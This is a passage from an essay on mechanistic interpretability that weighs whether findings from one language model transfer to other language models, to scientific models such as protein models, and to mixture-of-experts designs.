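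This is a strong argument about priorities because effort is limited. Barez and colleagues note that training one set of transcoders for a language model with 9 billion parameters can take thousands of GPU-hours. But checking the findings on other networks later is harder than it sounds, because somebody first has to build the altered inputs, labels and output measures that text readily provides. Focusing on language models also excludes less than it seems to, because many language-based systems now accept images, and some control robots.

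The division between language models and scientific models may also become less clear. If general-purpose language models take over scientific work such as designing proteins, studying them will cover more of what AI does, and specialised models will matter less as research subjects. Specialised models would still matter somewhat if the general ones used them as tools.

Such a shift would also weaken the assumption that a language model's features will be readable. If a language model works on a protein, some of its features may concern amino acids or binding sites, and a reader may learn little from the passages that activate them most. Interpretability researchers would then need the databases and laboratory measurements that protein researchers already use. The prospect of this shift is therefore a reason to concentrate on general-purpose models, but not on methods that suit only ordinary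 text.

### Transfer between language models

There is good reason to worry that a finding from one language model will not hold for the next, which would be a more basic problem than its failure on a protein model. Trott points out that the available models are not a representative sample of possible ones, because companies and laboratories built them for their own purposes. Few developers release models trained from several random seeds or checkpoints from different stages of training. The Pythia and OLMo 2 families are partial exceptions, so claims that depend on seed or training stage can at least be tested on them.

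The evidence so far is mixed. Hu and colleagues cite studies in which a circuit's algorithm stayed fairly consistent across training, tasks and model sizes, even when different components carried it out. But Ma and Rui found that patching the line break changed a planned rhyme in only one of the three model families they tested. Closely related models can also differ. In a paper listed in the INTERPLAY Workshop's *Accepted Papers*, Friedman, Gupta and colleagues report that autoencoders trained on Gemma 2 2B did poorly at reconstructing the activations of PaliGemma 2 3B, which extends the same model to images.

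Hu and colleagues recommend looking for the level of description at which a finding is stable. A claim about the algorithm might transfer to another network even though a claim about head 5 in layer 9 almost never will. This is sensible, but a description can also become stable by becoming vague. "The model uses earlier text to predict later text" is true of every language model but doesn't explain how any of them works. In their advice on causal roles, they also recommend stating what operation a component performs and then deriving predictions that could turn out to be false, which offers some protection against vagueness.

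A failed transfer can also be misleading. Hu and colleagues note that when researchers remove an attention head, later components often compensate, by an amount that varies with the input. Removing heads that do the same job in two models might therefore damage one model badly and the other hardly at all. Similarly, briefly silencing one brain region in zebra finches disrupted their song at once, but birds with permanent damage to the same region recovered. To compare two models, researchers have to measure what the head sends to later layers as well as how removing it changes the final answer.

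Language models are also moving away from the design that much of the research studied. Many now use a mixture of experts, in which each layer has several small MLPs and a router sends each token to a few of them. Barez and colleagues explain that patching an activation can change which experts later layers use, so researchers can't easily separate the effect of the patched information from that of the new route. If a router picks two of eight experts in each of 32 layers, there are 28 possible pairs per layer and about 2 × 10⁴⁶ possible routes through the network for a single token. Some models have 256 or more experts per layer.

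A circuit found in GPT-2 may therefore be a poor guide to a frontier language model, even though both generate text. For researchers concerned with safety, testing on a second and third family of language models, including a mixture-of-experts model, is more urgent than testing on a protein or weather model. Specialised networks like these are more useful for finding out which parts of a method depend on text.
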